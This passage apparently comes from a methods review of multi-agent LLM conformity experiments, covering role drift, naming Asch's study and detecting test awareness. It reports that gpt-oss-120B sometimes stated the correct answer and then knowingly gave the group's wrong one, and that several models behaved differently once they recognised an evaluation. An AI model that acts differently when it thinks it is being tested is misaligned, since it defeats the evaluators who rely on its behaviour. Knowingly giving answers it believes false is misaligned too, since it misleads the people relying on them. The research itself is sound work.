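Assigned roles can also weaken during a discussion. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutrality whether they were prompted to support or oppose a topic, while Grok remained strongly supportive. The paper suggests that talking to a different model weakened the roles, but the models may also have been returning to more moderate views of their own. An experimenter who wants peers that don't drift has to fix their messages in advance, not just assign them a stance.

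An experiment that compares elicited with assigned positions must display both in the prompt or hide both, because displaying a position can itself change how often a model gives in to its peers. Ni and Zou found that Qwen3.5-4B gave in to a unanimous majority on 8 percent of factual questions when the prompt showed the model's own earlier answer and on 89 percent when the prompt hid it.

Assigning positions does let the experimenter randomise them and balance them across conditions. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest using assigned positions to study how a group's initial mix of opinions affects its shift. A compromise is to assign only answers that the agent often gives alone, so that it doesn't have to state a view it wouldn't otherwise express. If it answers 2 in 45 percent of solo runs and 5 in 40 percent, the experimenter can choose either at random as its starting position.

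### When the model knows the experiment

Models' training data includes many descriptions of Asch's experiments and their results. A model that recognises the design might follow the majority because Asch's subjects famously did, or it might resist because the setup resembles a test in which the majority is wrong. The experiment would overstate the model's conformity in the first case and understate it in the second.

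In *The PIMMUR Principles* (September 2026 version), six recent models read the instructions from 576 simulations and tried to identify each simulation's purpose. They succeeded in 65 percent of cases overall, about 84 percent for studies of conformity and peer influence, and about 44 percent for group deliberation and collective choice, so freer discussion may be harder to recognise. The models were asked to identify the purpose, so these rates don't show how often a model thinks about it while answering, or whether doing so changes its answer.

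Researchers have disagreed about this last step. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) examined an experiment in which agents repeatedly tried to match one another's choices and seemed to develop shared conventions. When models were given the rules, they recognised a coordination game, and many predicted that the group would converge. The paper argues that the agents may simply have reproduced what they had learned about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the agents did not rigidly follow the strategy that models recommend when asked, so knowing about a game is not enough to explain how an agent plays it.

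#### Naming Asch

In the August 2026 preprint *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) adapted five classic psychology experiments for language models to test what happens when the prompt names the experiment. Each had a version that named the study and one that presented it as a routine task, and each used both textbook material and new material with the same structure. Bose also compared describing the model as agreeable, describing it as sceptical and independent, and not describing it at all.

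In the Asch version, five scripted peers gave the same wrong answer before the model judged the length of a line or matched a string of invented symbols. The table shows how often models without an assigned personality followed the peers.

| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
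| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

Naming the experiment had almost no effect on the two Llama models but greatly changed the behaviour of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Some of its responses included the correct answer followed by a statement that it would go along with the group, so in those cases it had evidently not misjudged the lines.

When the prompt also described the model as cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 percent of named trials with lines but only 3.8 percent of those with symbols. Bose sees this drop as a sign that the model was recalling a specific experiment. For gpt-oss-120B, the rate fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent, which suggests a more general response. But telling a model that it values group harmony comes close to instructing it to agree.

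The other four experiments used only gpt-oss-120B, and the effect of naming the study in the prompt varied among them. The framing experiment tested whether describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changed the model's choices. Framing had almost no effect when the prompt didn't name the study. When the prompt did name it, the effect was larger on new scenarios than on the textbook scenario, so the model can't have been merely repeating a memorised textbook answer. Irrelevant numbers did not sway its estimates of known facts, but it nearly copied them when estimating invented quantities, whether or not the prompt named the study. Money already spent on a failing project made practically no difference to its choices in any version.

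The fifth experiment asked the model to divide points between arbitrary groups, which it often refused to do. When the prompt used the traditional groups and named the study, the model refused in 23.8 percent of trials without a personality and about 2 percent of trials with one. Refusals could also distort moral experiments. If an agent refuses more often when its peers favour harm, the remaining answers come from a different selection of runs in each condition.

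Bose suggests that in some of the conformity reported elsewhere, models may be complying with the name of the experiment. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found conformity in all six of their models with an ordinary sentence-completion task. Bose's tasks had clear right answers, so peers had less room to influence the models than they would with a moral dilemma or a sentence that several words could complete.

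The models might also have recognised Asch's design in the trials that didn't name it, and resisted for that reason. Comparing these with trials that name the study doesn't isolate the effect of recognition, because a model could take "you are a participant in a replication of Asch" as a request to play the part.

#### Disguises and new material

A promise trial could be disguised as an editing job, in which the agent edits a reply for an advice column with notes from three colleagues in the margin. The no-peer control would be the same job without the notes. The colleagues should comment on the reply but not co-write it.

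New material helps when a model might remember the answer to a famous question. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou replaced Asch's lines with sentence completion, though their list of other participants still makes the task look like a conformity study. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of psychological test items, and found that models then responded differently from people. The same method would suit the classic dilemmas that Keshmirian and colleagues used. If pushing someone no longer saves anybody but group discussion still raises the ratings, concern for the greater good can't explain the increase.

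#### Asking afterwards

The experimenter can also ask the agent what it thought the task was for. This question should come after the agent has completed the task, and should be open at first, because asking "Did you recognise Asch's experiment?" reveals the purpose. Agents in the no-peer control should get the same question. If 20 percent of them also say they were in a conformity study, some of the apparent recognition in the peer condition is plausible guessing.

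A model's written reasoning may show that it recognises a test, even if nobody asks it. *Propensity Inference* (2026) could check this for only some models, because the reasoning of others was hidden or summarised. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) instead trained a classifier to detect test awareness from a model's internal activity. The classifier learned from passages that another model had labelled as aware or unaware, so its accuracy depends partly on those labels.

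Comparing recognised with unrecognised runs can mislead even if every run is labelled correctly. Suppose an agent is firm about one dilemma and undecided about another, and faces each one 100 times. It recognises the test in 60 runs of the first dilemma and 20 of the second. Whether or not it recognises the test, it adopts the peers' answer in 10 percent of runs of the first and 50 percent of the second. Across both dilemmas, it adopts the peers' answer in 20 percent of recognised runs and 37 percent of the others, although recognition has no effect. Comparing runs of the same dilemma avoids this error.

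Randomly adding a note about testing gives better evidence of cause than comparing runs by whether the model mentions being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) added such a note to a task in which information about a donation could bias a model's answer. Telling models that the prompt was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. Bias was also lower in runs where models mentioned being tested unprompted. A conformity experiment could add the testing note both with and without peers, since the note might change the agent's answers even when nobody disagrees.

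Bose proposes giving the task the wrong name, such as telling the model that a conformity task is a study of anchoring, to distinguish recognising the test from obeying its label. Another option is to vary the result the model is led to expect. In half the runs, the prompt could describe an earlier study in which most participants followed the group, and in the other half, one in which most kept their own answers. If the model adopts the peers' answer much more often after the first description, it is at least partly reproducing the result it has read about.
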